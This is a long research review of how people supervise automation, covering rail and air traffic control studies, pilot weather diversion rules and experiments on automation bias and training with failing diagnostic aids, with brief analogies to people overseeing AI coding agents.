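Simulated rail control is closer to supervision than weather flying is, because the trains keep moving and the person steps in only to reroute some of them. In *Operators who readily acquire patterns and cues, risk being miscued*, Brouwers, Wiggins and Griffin (2018) gave 75 students a 24-minute simulated rail control task. The students had a rule for matching trains to tracks. The sequence of trains also followed a hidden pattern, and anyone who spotted it could predict the next train and save some effort. The researchers changed the pattern abruptly three times.

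The students who were sensitive to cues and had also detected the pattern in the trains were more likely to keep relying on it after it changed. Their performance dipped only temporarily, and further changes did not affect it. This is a reason to change the patterns more than once during training, so that people meet their first misleading cue in an exercise. Supervisors of AI agents might need the same preparation, because an update to an agent could change which cues in its trace indicate a problem.

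The evidence does not support using speed as a simple measure of skill with cues. In *Cue utilisation predicts control room operators' performance* (2020), working operators of Australian power distribution networks searched for information on a screen over a sustained period. Those with higher cue utilisation responded faster than the rest and were just as accurate. But in *Cue utilization and cognitive load in novel task performance*, people with greater cue utilisation were consistently slower at a rail control task. The researchers thought this group might be saving mental effort while keeping up their accuracy. When people have time to spare, a slow response does not necessarily mean they were slow to understand what was happening.

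### How many cues should trigger a diversion

The Iowa State researchers separated cues from triggers, which are the events or limits at which a pilot stops watching and acts. Wood's triggers include weather much worse than the forecast, too little fuel to fly around a storm, a warning from air traffic control, and personal limits stricter than the legal ones. The recommendations also include a rule of thumb that pilots should leave their planned course once three or more weather cues have deteriorated.

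The rule is easy to remember, and pilots can commit to it on the ground, before they are partway through a journey they want to finish. It also takes account of several small changes that a pilot might dismiss one at a time. The proficient pilots said they looked for such combinations of subtle signs.

Counting cues, though, treats them as equally strong and independent. Lower cloud, darker cloud and poorer visibility may all come from the same approaching front. Three independent cues as strong as those in the worked example would raise the probability of trouble from 5% to about 59%, but three cues with a single cause might raise it only to about 14%.

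The consequences of each choice matter too. If diverting would take an afternoon and continuing could kill everyone on board, a pilot should not wait until trouble is more likely than not. Losing sight of the horizon ought to be reason enough to divert, even without two more cues. One reader of Wood's article, who has been flying for more than 53 years, singled out the gap between temperature and dew point. If the gap is down to four degrees and has been closing for an hour, the reader advises arranging an instrument flight or staying on the ground.

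A better rule might therefore tell pilots to divert after three weak cues, or after any one of a few strong ones. The number three is an untested recommendation so far, and seven interviews cannot show that it works better than two or four. Researchers could test it by teaching groups of pilots to divert after different numbers of cues, then having them fly through simulated weather that sometimes worsens and sometimes clears.

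## How air traffic controllers allow for uncertainty

Air traffic controllers work to an exact limit, whereas pilots in worsening weather have to judge for themselves when conditions are too bad. In the high-altitude airspace that most of this research covers, two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. They lose separation only if they breach both limits at once. One aircraft can therefore climb through another's altitude, provided it gets 1,000 feet above before the two come within 5 nautical miles.

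To detect a conflict, the controller has to predict such a breach several minutes ahead. According to SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, this is arguably the most complex part of the job. Resolving a conflict is relatively straightforward once the controller has identified it.

Predictions of an aircraft's position may be wrong because wind, weight, temperature, engine settings and airline rules all affect its ground speed. Controllers have tools that project each aircraft forward from its current speed and heading, but these give a single future position with no indication of how far off it could be.

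### Predicting a range instead of a point

*Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1* (Loft, Bolland and colleagues, 2007) proposes that controllers predict a range of possible positions for each aircraft. At any future moment, the range runs from where the aircraft would be at its lowest plausible speed to where it would be at its highest. These two speeds are the uncertainty bounds. In the model, the controller intervenes if the ranges of two aircraft come within five miles of each other while their possible altitudes are less than 1,000 feet apart.

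The researchers set the bounds at 2% above and below the current speed for experts and 1% for trainees. They reasoned that trainees have seen less variation in how aircraft perform and so trust the prediction tools more. They also added random noise, because people do not judge every pair in the same way.

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude on tracks that cross at right angles. Both are flying at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. One is 80 miles from the crossing point and the other is 90. If they hold their speeds, the closest they will come to each other is this ten-mile difference divided by √2, or 7.1 miles, so they should pass safely.

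By the time the two aircraft are closest, each will have flown about 85 miles, and 2% of that is 1.7 miles. In the worst case, the leading aircraft is 1.7 miles behind its predicted position and the other is 1.7 miles ahead. The gap shrinks from 10 miles to 6.6, and the closest distance falls to 4.7 miles, so an expert with 2% bounds would intervene. With 1% bounds, the gap shrinks only to 8.3 miles and the closest distance to 5.9, so a trainee using them would leave the pair alone.

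An error in speed matters more the longer the aircraft still have to fly. For the same speeds and crossing angle, and leaving out the random noise, the controller would intervene if the predicted closest distance were below these values:

| Time until the aircraft are closest | Trainee with 1% bounds | Expert with 2% bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5.6 miles | 6.1 miles |
| 10 minutes | 6.1 miles | 7.3 miles |
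| 15 minutes | 6.7 miles | 8.4 miles |

If both aircraft in the example held their speeds for another minute and a half, a breach would no longer be possible within the 2% bounds. The expert could wait for this clearer answer but would have to remember to check the pair again.

### How controllers and trainees judged 36 pairs

Loft and colleagues tested the model on 13 controllers from the Brisbane control centre, who had 15 years' experience on average, and seven trainees with one year of training. One at a time, each person saw 36 pairs of aircraft cruising at the same altitude on converging tracks. At their displayed speeds, the aircraft would pass between 0 and 20 miles apart, and 12 of the pairs would come within five miles. Participants could measure distances and project the tracks on screen. They said how likely they were to intervene, either now or later. The researchers asked them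 to imagine being moderately busy and to allow for the usual uncertainty of real traffic.

Experts and trainees both intervened in every real conflict. Experts also intervened more often than trainees when the aircraft would have passed safely, as the model predicted.

The model's predictions closely matched the decisions of both groups, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers ran the study to calibrate the model and a simpler rule could also explain why experts intervened more. Experts might just add a fixed few miles to the limit, whereas uncertainty bounds produce a margin that grows with the time left until the aircraft are closest. The aircraft in the study were between 5 and 15 minutes from their closest point, so the data could help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports the decisions only by distance.

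Controllers have looked much less competent in other experiments. Loft and colleagues cite one in which controllers missed 65% of conflicts and another in which they missed 10%, even though they had no other work to do. In both, the instructions counted a pair as a conflict only if the aircraft would breach the limit, and the controllers mostly had to work without their usual prediction tools. Controllers normally ask whether they can be sure that two aircraft will stay apart, which is usually easier to answer than whether the aircraft will breach the limit.

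### Skill, caution or waste

Judged only by unnecessary interventions, the experts in Brisbane did worse than people with a year's training. Loft and colleagues report that Bisseret (1981) found something similar. Only 30% of the pairs in which Bisseret's experts intervened would have lost separation, and the trainees were also more accurate at telling conflicts from safe pairs.

Bisseret argued that experts would rather make a rough, cautious judgment than spend time on exact calculations. Trainees knew just as well how terrible a collision would be, but they had not yet learned to factor that risk into their decisions. Loft and colleagues suggest that trainees may also overestimate the accuracy of their prediction tools. If so, trainees appeared more precise partly because they ignored uncertainty that experts had learned to allow for.

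The 30% figure alone does not show that the experts were wasting effort. In the earlier example, stopping the coding agent was the right decision even though two-thirds of the stops turned out to be unnecessary. Turning an aircraft takes a radio call and adds a few miles to its flight, which is much less serious than a loss of separation.

An unnecessary turn can also save attention, because a controller who leaves a possible conflict alone has to keep checking it. Borst, Visser and colleagues, in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection*, describe how experts often send the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one, a "set-and-forget" solution that needs little further monitoring. For a controller with a dozen other aircraft to watch, the reduced monitoring may justify a few unnecessary turns.

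Bisseret's controllers seem to have adjusted their margins to the type of uncertainty, which is the best sign of their skill. On average, they wanted about ten miles between two aircraft before calling the pair safe, twice the legal minimum. Vertically, they wanted about 3,000 feet, three times the minimum. Controllers generally find climbs and descents harder to predict than level flight, and their tools give them little help with either. Nervousness alone would not obviously explain why the vertical margin was proportionally larger.

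*A Theory and Model of Conflict Detection in Air Traffic Control* (Loft, Bolland and colleagues, 2009) attributes safety margins to what controllers expect of aircraft and also to a bias that favours safety over accuracy. When the researchers changed the task instructions to alter controllers' margins, the model's values moved in the predicted direction, so instructions alone can shift a controller's response threshold.

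It is unclear whether the experts' margins were the right size. The 2007 study classed a pair of aircraft as safe if they would stay apart at their displayed speeds, so experts got no credit for guarding against a change of speed. The study also did not compare the 2% bounds with how much the speeds of real aircraft vary. A fairer test would let simulated aircraft speed up and slow down as real ones do, then count the losses of separation that each group prevented and the turns it used to do so.

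In *Learning Uncertainty Parameters for Tactical Conflict Resolution*, Degaugue, Gotteland and Durand (2021) tried to work out how much uncertainty controllers allow for by looking at how they solve conflicts between aircraft. They took conflicts that 17 qualified controllers at the Reims control centre in France had solved. A computer searched for the amount of uncertainty at which those solutions would only just have kept the aircraft five miles apart. The method had worked well on artificial solutions for which the researchers knew the correct amount.

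Degaugue and colleagues estimated that controllers allowed for a speed uncertainty of about 0.8% in conflicts between two aircraft and about 1.4% in conflicts between three. Both figures are below the 2% that Loft and colleagues used for experts. However, Degaugue's model treated heading errors and pilot delays separately, whereas the single speed range in Loft's model may have to account for these as well. The estimated allowance for a pilot's delay in starting a turn was 145 seconds with two aircraft and only 22 seconds with three. Degaugue and colleagues suggest that controllers took longer to analyse the harder conflicts and so acted later, when there was less room for a large margin.

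These numbers are not precise enough to use as training targets. Even with the best estimates, the model's average error was more than two miles, which is large compared with a five-mile limit. Controllers also solved the same conflict in very different ways, and the researchers question how reliable their own results are. An instructor who tells every trainee to assume 2% may be teaching a figure that experts don't use.

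### Training students with a map of the safe options

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have tried to speed up training with a display called the solution space diagram, a circular map of every combination of speed and heading that a chosen aircraft could fly. Shaded triangles cover the combinations that would lead to a loss of separation. If the line representing the aircraft's current course and speed ends inside a triangle, there is a conflict, and the controller can solve it by turning the aircraft until the line ends outside.

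Borst and colleagues presented the experiment in 2016. Sixteen aerospace students learned to recognise five types of conflict and the best solution to each, such as sending the slower aircraft behind. Half also trained with the diagram. The course took about three hours, spread over two days with a day's break between them. In the final test, everyone used an ordinary radar display and dealt with five short scenarios of three aircraft each. The researchers excluded one outlier from each group, which left seven students in each.

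The groups did not differ significantly in how well or how quickly they recognised and solved conflicts. In one right-angle crossing, a third aircraft made the usual solution unsafe. Three of the seven students trained without the diagram chose the wrong aircraft to turn, compared with one of the seven trained with it. The researchers had hoped for this result, but a difference of two people could easily be chance. Students who had used the diagram also tended to reflect more and act later. That might be a good habit in a beginner, but experienced controllers need to be decisive.

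*Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019) analysed the same experiment further and did find one clear benefit. In four of the five conflict types, students trained with the diagram added significantly less distance to the aircraft's routes. They were also more likely to consider secondary goals, such as getting each aircraft back to its planned exit point.

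Students with the diagram may have achieved shorter routes partly by leaving thinner margins. During training, they steered aircraft precisely to just outside the triangles. In the final test, they sometimes turned an aircraft back towards its exit too early and then had to correct it. The simulated aircraft flew exactly as instructed, so students could leave thin margins without any risk from gusts of wind. A display with sharp edges could teach people to treat the prediction as exact, a mistake Loft and colleagues suspect trainees already make. Blurred edges that widened with time might avoid this.

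The experiment also provides little evidence about knowing when to intervene, because every test scenario contained a conflict and an alert pointed it out. No student could intervene unnecessarily with a safe pair of aircraft or overlook a dangerous one. Every student also kept the aircraft more than six miles apart in the short scenarios, so neither kind of training could do better than the other on safety.

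Stoof (2020) found a further drawback in a larger experiment, reported in *Supporting Discovery Learning in Air Traffic Control through Ecological Interfaces*, a master's thesis at Delft. Stoof trained 28 people on a task with a hidden rule of thumb. Those given a supporting display became more aware of the rule but did not use it more. They also came to depend on the display, which Stoof removed without warning. Stoof recommends trying a display whose elements disappear gradually during training.

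### Asking supervisors questions while the automation works

Students in those experiments controlled the traffic themselves. *Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022) examines the case where automation runs the whole sector and a person only watches. About every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question about the traffic appeared in a window beside the radar. The window also kept a count of the supervisor's right and wrong answers. Some questions needed only a look at the screen, such as whether an aircraft was a heavy type. Others required a forecast, such as whether a conflict would become critical in a given number of minutes.

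The eight participants were university staff and students, because professional controllers were not available. They supervised for either 7 or 29 minutes before the automation failed and they had to take over. Their workload then jumped, but by less if the earlier questions had been the more demanding kind, especially after the longer wait. They controlled the traffic no better, perhaps because answering questions gave them no practice at directing aircraft.

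All the participants answered questions, so the study can compare easier questions with harder ones but cannot show whether either kind is better than none. An alarm also signalled each failure, so participants did not have to notice failures themselves. Kim and colleagues doubt that the questions would suit a working control room, where they would distract controllers, but think they could be useful in training. A trainee could watch the automation do the job while the questions directed their attention to the right parts of it.

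### Teaching people how wrong a prediction might be

None of these experiments taught people how far to trust a prediction, although this may be one of the more trainable parts of the skill. Instructions may be enough to widen trainees' margins, but teaching them when a wide margin is justified takes more work.

An exercise could freeze a simulation ten minutes before two aircraft are due to pass. Trainees would estimate how far apart the aircraft will be when they pass, giving a range they are 90% sure of. The simulation would then continue without intervention, with realistic changes in speed. If only 30 out of 50 results fell within a trainee's ranges, the trainee would be trusting predictions too much. If all 50 did and the ranges were very wide, the trainee would probably be turning aircraft unnecessarily. Mixing short forecasts with long ones, and level flight with climbs, would show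 trainees when they need wider margins.

Recordings of real traffic would be a poor substitute because controllers had already turned most of the aircraft that looked dangerous, so predictions of trouble would seem wrong more often than they were.

Nobody appears to have tested such an exercise with controllers. Someone who oversees a coding agent could practise similarly by listing the files the agent might change in the next ten minutes and comparing the list with the trace. The agent's plan is a single prediction, like the projected track on a radar screen, and the supervisor has to learn how far agents tend to stray from it.

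### When the automation has margins of its own

Air traffic control is moving towards automation that resolves conflicts itself. The US transportation secretary says AI will enter the system gradually and under human oversight, as Ryan reported in *Duffy* (2026) for the news site AVweb. The Maastricht centre, which controls high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing a system in which automation handles simple flights and controllers keep complex ones.

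de Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, studied that arrangement with Maastricht's controllers. When the controllers could choose which flights to hand over, they mostly ignored the computer's suggestions. They preferred to divide flights according to how much each interacted with others. The dissertation concludes that the automation should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and work within the same constraints. This would reduce conflicts between a flight under human control and one under automatic control.

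Differences in margins could cause trouble in the same way. Degaugue and colleagues point out that if a conflict detection tool allows for too much uncertainty, it will alert controllers to situations that are not a problem. If it allows for too little, controllers will feel unsafe and keep watching pairs that the tool doesn't flag. If automation with 1% bounds were responsible for the two aircraft in the worked example, it would leave them alone, and an expert with 2% bounds might take over. But if the automation rechecks every few seconds and can still turn an aircraft in time, there is no exception in Dekker and Woods's sense. The expert can judge this only by knowing how late the automation will act.

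*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) recommends teaching controllers the logic behind their systems, so that they know what the automation should be doing in a given traffic situation. Barshi, a NASA researcher, also wants them to maintain a "proper paranoia", an awareness that even very reliable automation may do something unexpected with little warning. Understanding the logic could help controllers tell good automated decisions from bad ones, but paranoia alone would probably just make them intervene more.

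Research from 2025 and 2026 seems to have focused more on the automation's competence than on training its supervisors. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted a certified simulator course for trainee controllers so that human experts could use it to assess AI agents. They argue that automatic scoring is not enough because good controlling is too hard to reduce to numbers. The same simulator runs could also help train supervisors. Trainees could watch an agent's run, mark where they would have taken over, and compare their marks with the instructors'.

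## Practising with automation that fails

The easiest way to keep supervisors wary of reliable automation is to tell them that it can fail. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared this with a more laborious method, in which trainees experience failures while still learning. In one of their experiments, most students who had only been warned missed the first failure, while most who had already experienced some failures caught it.

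### A simulated spacecraft and its diagnostic aid

Most of the evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of the life-support system in a spacecraft cabin. Psychologists built the original version, the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), to study how stress affects people doing complex work. Five subsystems keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits without human help until something breaks. A valve may leak, block or stick open, or a sensor may fail.

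When a diagnostic aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) detects such a fault, a master alarm comes on and the aid displays a diagnosis, usually with steps for dealing with it. The supervisor is supposed to check the diagnosis against the instruments before ordering a repair. The repair takes 60 seconds and doesn't work if the diagnosis was wrong, so a supervisor who followed bad advice soon finds out.

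The aid can fail by overlooking a fault, which invites an omission error, or by giving the wrong diagnosis, which invites a commission error.

Each instrument stays blank until the supervisor clicks on it, and the reading disappears after ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so researchers can see how much evidence each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that two to four readings are enough to check most diagnoses, and that the readings in the experiment plainly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Supervisors also have to note the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, and these tasks compete with checking for their attention.

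### Two missed alarms

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded for not following the procedure. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On a second day, they practised with the diagnostic aid AFIRA for an hour and dealt with ten faults. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it.

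The aid then worked perfectly throughout practice for half of the students, but missed two of the ten faults for the other half. The researchers made sure these students noticed the misses by having them write down every fault and giving them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. It got the next two right, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

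| | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were tiny, so the percentages for the first missed fault correspond to only about eight students out of ten and two out of eleven. Still, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), and it fits with the first row, which shows that the experienced students looked at the instruments more often while everything seemed normal.

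By the second fault that the automation missed, the gap had nearly closed because the warned students had improved. They had apparently learned from one real miss what the others learned during practice. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. People handle the first failure after a period of reliable automation much worse than later ones.

Supervisors would therefore learn the same thing on the job eventually, but the first failure could do real damage. They may also wait longer for it if the automation is more reliable. If an aid is wrong once in 500 cases and a supervisor sees five cases a day, the first error will come after 100 working days on average. By then the supervisor will have months of evidence that checking is a waste of time.

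The experiment does not show how much the warning contributed, because every student received it. The practice also combined missed alarms with the experimenter's feedback about them. An instructor who used missed alarms without feedback might get a weaker result, because trainees who never find out that they overlooked a fault have no reason to change.

### Distrust stays with the part that failed

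The practice did not reduce commission errors. About three-quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair at the end of the test, and the proportion was almost the same in both groups. Students who had learned not to rely on the alarm still relied on the diagnosis. Both groups had opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking the diagnosis before they ordered repairs.

With 23 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on commission errors. But Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that produced the opposite pattern. In that experiment, the aid gave false diagnoses during practice. Students who had encountered them checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not look at the instruments any more often when no alarm was showing.

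In both experiments, people became more careful about the function that had failed and treated the rest of the aid as before. This was reasonable. The students who practised with missed alarms also saw the aid diagnose eight faults correctly, which is some evidence that its diagnoses were sound. Bahner and colleagues consider this ability to distinguish between functions desirable because it lets supervisors check where checking is needed.

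This result contrasts with the pasteurisation experiments of Muir and Moray, who found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another. This may be because Muir and Moray had operators rate their trust, whereas the Berlin researchers counted what people checked. After a failure, people may trust the whole system less but change only one of their checking habits.

Practising with one type of failure offers little protection against another. For example, a programmer who has seen a coding agent's safety filter let a dangerous command through may watch the agent's commands more closely but still accept its explanation of why a test failed. Bahner and colleagues recommend that a course cover every function of the automation and the failures associated with each.

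A later experiment with 45 people suggests that the problem persists beyond the day of training. They trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant with an automatic repair facility that was fully reliable for one group, missed faults for another, and misdiagnosed them for the third. A week later, all three groups spent three hours with automation that both missed and misdiagnosed faults. Those who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they met a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults.

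Automation that gives a confident wrong answer seems to be more dangerous than automation that overlooks something, at least in this kind of plant. The wrong answer arrives with an alarm that confirms something is wrong, and it offers a plausible explanation just when the supervisor wants one. This is awkward for anyone planning a course, because the obvious failure to rehearse is automation that overlooks something.

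### One wrong diagnosis at the start

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested practice with wrong diagnoses on a larger group of 88 engineering students. All of them first learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test of that skill. As before, the researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect. This time, AFIRA also carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

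For half of the students, the first diagnosis of the working session was wrong. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students accepted that final diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final, wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

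Experiencing a single failure early on seems to have cut commission errors by more than three-quarters. Reichenbach and colleagues report a p-value below 0.03, but an exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 0.049. The benefit is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

Students who had seen a run of 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to be misled by a wrong one than those who had seen five, although a longer run might be expected to make people more careless. Both errors in the experienced group came after the longer run, but two errors are too few to show that the protection was wearing off. The longest session lasted only about two hours, so the experiment did not test what happens over months.

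The researchers also tracked how much the students trusted the aid. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But students who had met a failure went on opening more of the readings they needed throughout the session, 97.4% compared with 92.0% among the others. An instructor who wants to know whether trainees still check the automation should therefore watch what they do, because their trust ratings may have returned to normal while their checking habits have not, or the other way round.

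The extra checking did not make students significantly slower to decide. It may also be a better kind of caution than WeatherWise produced, since that course seems mainly to have lowered pilots' response threshold. A student who opens the instruments can tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one, which improves sensitivity. The researchers did not report how many correct diagnoses each group rejected, which would be needed to confirm this.

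How well this carries over depends on how much a check can reveal. In AutoCAMS, a few clicks are enough to tell whether the automation is right. Checking an AI agent's explanation of a bug may take half an hour and still be inconclusive, so someone who has learned to be suspicious may stop more sound work without catching many more faults.

### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

The Berlin researchers had assumed that people follow wrong advice mainly because they don't check it. In the first of two experiments that Manzey and colleagues published in 2012, this explained only some of the errors. (The second is the experiment with 88 students.)

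The first had 56 students, and 42 of them worked with one of three versions of the aid. One version only diagnosed faults, another also recommended actions, and the third carried the actions out after the student confirmed. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Between 36% and 50% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, depending on the version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 14 students who worked without any aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

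The students would have done better without the aid when it failed, but over the whole period they did better with it. Aided students got almost every other fault right, so about 98% of their diagnoses were correct even counting the failure, compared with an average of about 91% for unaided students. A course that made people afraid to use the aid would therefore do more harm than the bias it was meant to correct.

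Eighteen students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading once the numbers stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

In the 2008 experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it. But in the 2012 experiment, the two groups behaved alike while the aid was working properly, both in how many of the necessary readings they opened and in how long they spent on each. Instructors may therefore be unable to use logs of these checks to identify people at risk before the aid fails.

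To find out what was going on, the researchers added a questionnaire to the experiment with 88 students. The simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and the student then had to report which readings they had opened and what these had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the flow had been much lower.
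- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, 73 could recall all the readings they needed. The researchers compare the second group's errors to looking without seeing, because these students still went through the checks they had learned but had stopped paying attention to the results.

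The numbers are small, and misremembering a reading a moment later doesn't prove that a student never took it in. The student might have registered the low flow, accepted the diagnosis and then remembered a reading that fitted it. But the times from the other experiment also suggest that people missed the contradiction, because noticing it would probably have slowed them down.

If this explanation is right, requiring supervisors to open certain screens before they approve something will not be enough. A programmer can scroll through every line a coding agent has changed and absorb none of it. An instructor could try having trainees state, before they open an instrument, what it should show if the diagnosis is correct, so that they compare the reading with their own prediction. The Berlin researchers asked their questions only after the decision, so their experiments did not test whether asking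 them earlier would help.

Students also skipped more steps when checking was laborious. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, which needed two readings, but 91.1% for the hardest, which required them to adjust the system and watch how it responded. Students whose aid carried out the repairs skipped the most steps on the hardest faults, mainly the adjustments. Practice with failures should therefore include some that only the laborious checks will reveal.

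### Whether training can prevent automation bias

All of this seems to contradict a well-known 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In it, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

An older experiment had already shown that instructions can have some effect. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes a test in which 144 students worked alone or in pairs on a simplified flying task. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, respond when gauges entered a red zone, and press a button as they passed points on a map. An automated aid announced most of these events, but it missed six and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the gauges and the map were always right.

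The experiment compared three sets of instructions. One group of students was told that they could verify the aid's directions, and a second that they must. The third group was told that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. The third group made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.31 for students told they must verify and 3.84 for those told they could.

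The explanation did not reduce omission errors, and *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports the same result. Neither working with a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction reduced either kind of error. The "Verify" result fits the Berlin finding that people can carry out the steps of a check without really checking.

Perhaps the explanation helped only with commission errors because a wrong instruction prompts people to remember what they have learned. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts them, so they need a habit of checking the gauges, and a few minutes of explanation may not create one. In another experiment that Skitka reports, with 80 students, those who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while those who had never had an aid missed 0.18. In Berlin, practice with missed alarms did improve the habit of checking,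 so the two methods may complement each other.

These experiments conflict with the review less than they seem to, because training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. After practice with missed alarms, 18% of students still overlooked a fault, and after Skitka's explanation, students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. These results support the review if it means that no course will make supervisors immune, but contradict it if it means that training makes no difference.

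The review was probably not meant in the stronger sense. Manzey worked on both the review and the Berlin experiments, and when he and his colleagues suggested in 2012 that operators' training should include practical experience of failures, they cited the review in support. The remark about simple practice is also compatible with their results, because more hours with an aid that always works differ from an hour with one that sometimes fails.

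A more serious doubt is whether the benefit would last in ordinary work. The Berlin experiments used students who had known the system for a few days at most, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments compress into hours what normally develops over months or years. In the experiment with a test a week after training, the training's effect on trust disappeared during the test session. Its effect on checking may last longer, as it did among the 88 students, but nobody in that experiment had to keep checking for more than an afternoon.

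The artificial failure rates are another difficulty. The aid missed one fault in five during the 2008 practice, and a supervisor who expected that rate at work would waste a lot of time on checks. The 2010 result suggests that training may need fewer failures, because one wrong diagnosis was enough to change what people did. A course could perhaps include each type of failure once or twice, tell trainees that failures are much rarer in real use, and repeat the exercise every few months. The same would apply to failures planted in the runs of AI agents.

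The Berlin students also knew how to diagnose every fault by hand before they used the aid, so they could work out the right answer once they stopped trusting it. Training supervisors for faults they have never seen is a separate problem. To settle how much operators benefit from practising with failing automation, researchers would need to train experienced operators this way, wait several months, and then count both the wrong diagnoses they accept and the correct ones they reject.

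## Preparing for faults that were never rehearsed

The Berlin students learned every fault in advance, but few supervisors can. A course has time to cover only some of the possible faults, and nobody has thought of all of them. Trainers therefore need to teach the faults they do cover in a way that also prepares people for the rest.

In *Designing training for process control simulators* (2009), Kluge, Sauer and colleagues reviewed research and organisations' practices in simulator training for industries such as oil and nuclear power. They found little rigorous research on which methods were effective. Training varied considerably between organisations and often had little basis in theory or evidence.

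Several of the reviewers also ran experiments on CAMS, the simulated spacecraft life-support system, in which trainees had no diagnostic aid. When a part failed, trainees had to adjust the controls to keep the cabin safe and also find the failed part so they could choose the right repair.

### Drill, shifting emphasis and frozen screens

In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues (2010) taught the same five faults to three groups of students from technical subjects. Forty students completed the experiment. They had a five-hour session that ended with a test, and took further tests two and six weeks after training.

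Thirteen students had drill and practice. They read about each fault for three minutes, memorised the steps for dealing with it and then worked through those steps five times.

Another 13 people had emphasis shift training, in which trainees practise one part of a job at a time while the whole task keeps running. In one exercise they only steadied the cabin, and in another they only looked for the fault. They practised each fault three times. This training aims to teach people to divide their attention deliberately.

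The remaining 14 had the same emphasis shift training with questions added. From the third fault onwards, the simulation froze once during each exercise. The students then had to say, for example, how the temperature stood, what that meant and what they needed to do now. They discussed their answers with the instructor. (The group without questions spent this time on a talk about recruiting astronauts and part of a documentary.)

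The table shows the percentage of diagnoses that were wrong. The averages in the last column give each test equal weight.

| | At once | After 2 weeks | After 6 weeks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised faults, drill | 21.5 | 51.3 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Practised faults, emphasis shift | 40.0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 46.7 |
| Practised faults, emphasis shift and questions | 50.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
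| Novel faults, drill | 46.2 | 51.3 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Novel faults, emphasis shift | 38.5 | 51.3 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Novel faults, emphasis shift and questions | 53.6 | 52.4 | 35.7 | 47.2 |

Drill was the best preparation for faults the students had practised. Drilled students also found these faults faster, taking 269 seconds on average compared with 317 for students who had answered questions.

Burkolter and colleagues conclude that the questions helped with novel faults, but the table supports this only weakly. Averaged over the three tests, the students who answered questions got almost the same share of novel faults wrong as the drilled students. They did better only at six weeks, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The percentages for that test work out to 15 wrong diagnoses out of 42 for the students who answered questions and 18 out of 39 for the drilled students.

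The conclusion rests on a statistical interaction (p < 0.10), meaning that the gap between the groups seemed to depend on the type of fault. The interaction arose mostly because the students who answered questions did poorly on practised faults. They diagnosed novel faults a little faster than the drilled students, by about 13 seconds on average.

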